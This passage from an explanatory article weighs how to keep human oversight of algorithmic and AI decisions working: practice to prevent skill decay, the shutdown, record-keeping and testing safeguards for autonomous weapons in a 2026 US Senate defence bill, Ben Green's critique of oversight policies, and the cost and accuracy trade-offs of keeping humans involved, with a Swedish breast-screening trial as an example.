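The comparison is worth continuing on a smaller scale after a successful trial. If caseworkers still decide one request in ten without the software, they stay in practice and the office can tell when the software gets worse.

### Practice without AI

Aviation has the longest experience with keeping up skills that machines have taken over. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. A study published the next year suggests that pilots need practice at the mental tasks of flying more than at handling the controls. Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' handling of the controls was mostly intact, even if they seldom practised it. They had much more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map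 display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these mental tasks.

The finding is worrying for reserved decisions because they consist almost entirely of mental tasks. It also implies that carrying out the routine steps by hand won't be enough practice. A caseworker who fills in forms from a software summary gets no practice at finding a contradiction in a bank statement, which is a skill she needs.

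No one knows how much practice is enough, but the lost output is easy to estimate. If software lets a caseworker decide three times as many claims, spending one day in ten without it reduces her output by about 7 per cent. The US Senate Armed Services Committee's 2027 defence bill would order a comprehensive assessment of how AI affects essential warfighting skills, with a senior official in charge, according to the committee's summary. The assessment would be an unusually large study of the question.

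### The weapons safeguards in the Senate committee's bill

The same bill combines several remedies for autonomous weapons. Besides writing the Pentagon's existing review process into law, it would require that these systems:

- let human operators supervise them, and give operators adequate data for doing so;
- include a way to intervene or shut them down;
- have fail-safes that allow manual control;
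- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The department would also have to set up an incident repository covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. According to the Arms Control Association, the text largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it into the draft. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not trying to hold autonomous weapons back.

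The records could matter most. The dispute over Lavender has lasted for years because outsiders can't see how the system marked people or how officers checked the names. Records of the system's data and logic would show only how it marked people. To find out whether officers exercised judgment, investigators would also need to know how long each officer spent on a name, what information they opened and how often they rejected a name. Similarly, a shutdown button helps only if the operator notices that something is wrong, and manual control helps only if the crew has practised it.

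The repository would collect near misses, which are far more common than disasters and so give earlier warning. It would depend on people reporting their own mistakes. MeriTalk reports that the House committee's version has a comparable programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department.

The bill also makes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for testing whether the safeguards work. The director's office would have to ensure that the weapons perform as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, so the office might thoroughly test far fewer systems just as the military buys more of them.

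The bill might also give some of the testing to a less independent body. It would permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, and a Senate staffer told Breaking Defense (2026) that the command would get "some test and evaluation authorities". PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, describes the command's leader as the main operational tester for such systems. A commander responsible for putting drones into service knows how they will be used, but also has a reason to want them to pass.

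None of this was law in early December 2026. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records that a motion to end debate on taking up the bill failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, with 60 votes needed. Negotiators from the two chambers then worked on a combined defence bill. On 4 December, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that they could release it within days. It was still unclear whether the combined bill would keep the weapons safeguards.

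### Ben Green's objection

All these remedies assume that human oversight is worth repairing. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that it often isn't. He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that most people cannot perform the oversight these policies require. The policies then do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and can blame that official if something goes wrong.

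Green wants to reverse the order by requiring an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision at all and to give evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after the public and its representatives had reviewed and approved both justifications. Cigna's arrangement would fail under this rule if it were a government programme, because nobody could show that a doctor can review a claim in 1.2 seconds.

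Australia's Robodebt scheme supports Green's insistence on public review. A royal commission later established that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the scheme's method of averaging people's incomes was not consistent with the law, but the scheme went ahead. Officials could have ignored an internal justification too, whereas a published one would have given welfare groups something to challenge before the first debt notice went out.

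The proposal has weaknesses too. It requires evidence about the new system but not about the existing human process, so a slow or prejudiced process could continue without anyone having to justify it. An agency could also hire consultants to produce a favourable study. And the best evidence about oversight comes from real cases, so the agency can't collect it before it has permission to use the system. A small trial with planted errors and a comparison group would solve this last problem, provided the agency needed further approval before expanding it.

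Green's argument and the remedies are more compatible than they look. If reviewers still catch only 6 per cent of planted errors after their caseload is capped and they have had a year of training, the agency has learned that this form of oversight doesn't work. It should drop the system, redesign the reviewers' job, or ask the legislature for permission to automate the decision openly.

### What the safeguards cost

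Keeping a decision with humans takes time and money, and it can cause errors that software alone would have avoided. If the careful reviewer with 1,000 applications had to judge each file before seeing the recommendation, she would spend twelve minutes on each instead of three. That would add 150 hours, or about €6,000 at €40 an hour, and if she worked alone, the last applicant would wait about a month longer.

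Suppose she now catches 40 of the 50 errors, up from 28. But she has also become more attached to her own answers, as the veterinary radiologists apparently did, and rejects 30 correct recommendations, up from two. The office has paid €6,000, and wrong outcomes have risen from 24 to 40. That could still be the right choice if the 12 extra errors she catches would have made families lose their homes and the 28 extra wrong rejections only delay a payment by a day, but it would make no sense for parking permits.

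Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. As AI improves, it will be better than people at more decisions, so accuracy will become a weaker reason for keeping a human involved.

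Some designs avoid much of the trade-off by using people where they are most useful. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, software sorted breast scans by risk. One radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest, with the software's marks to help, while in the comparison group two radiologists generally read every scan. Radiologists in the AI group detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the other group, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. Radiologists still decided which women to call back. A law requiring two human readings of every scan would have kept more people involved but, on these figures, would have left about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women undetected at screening.
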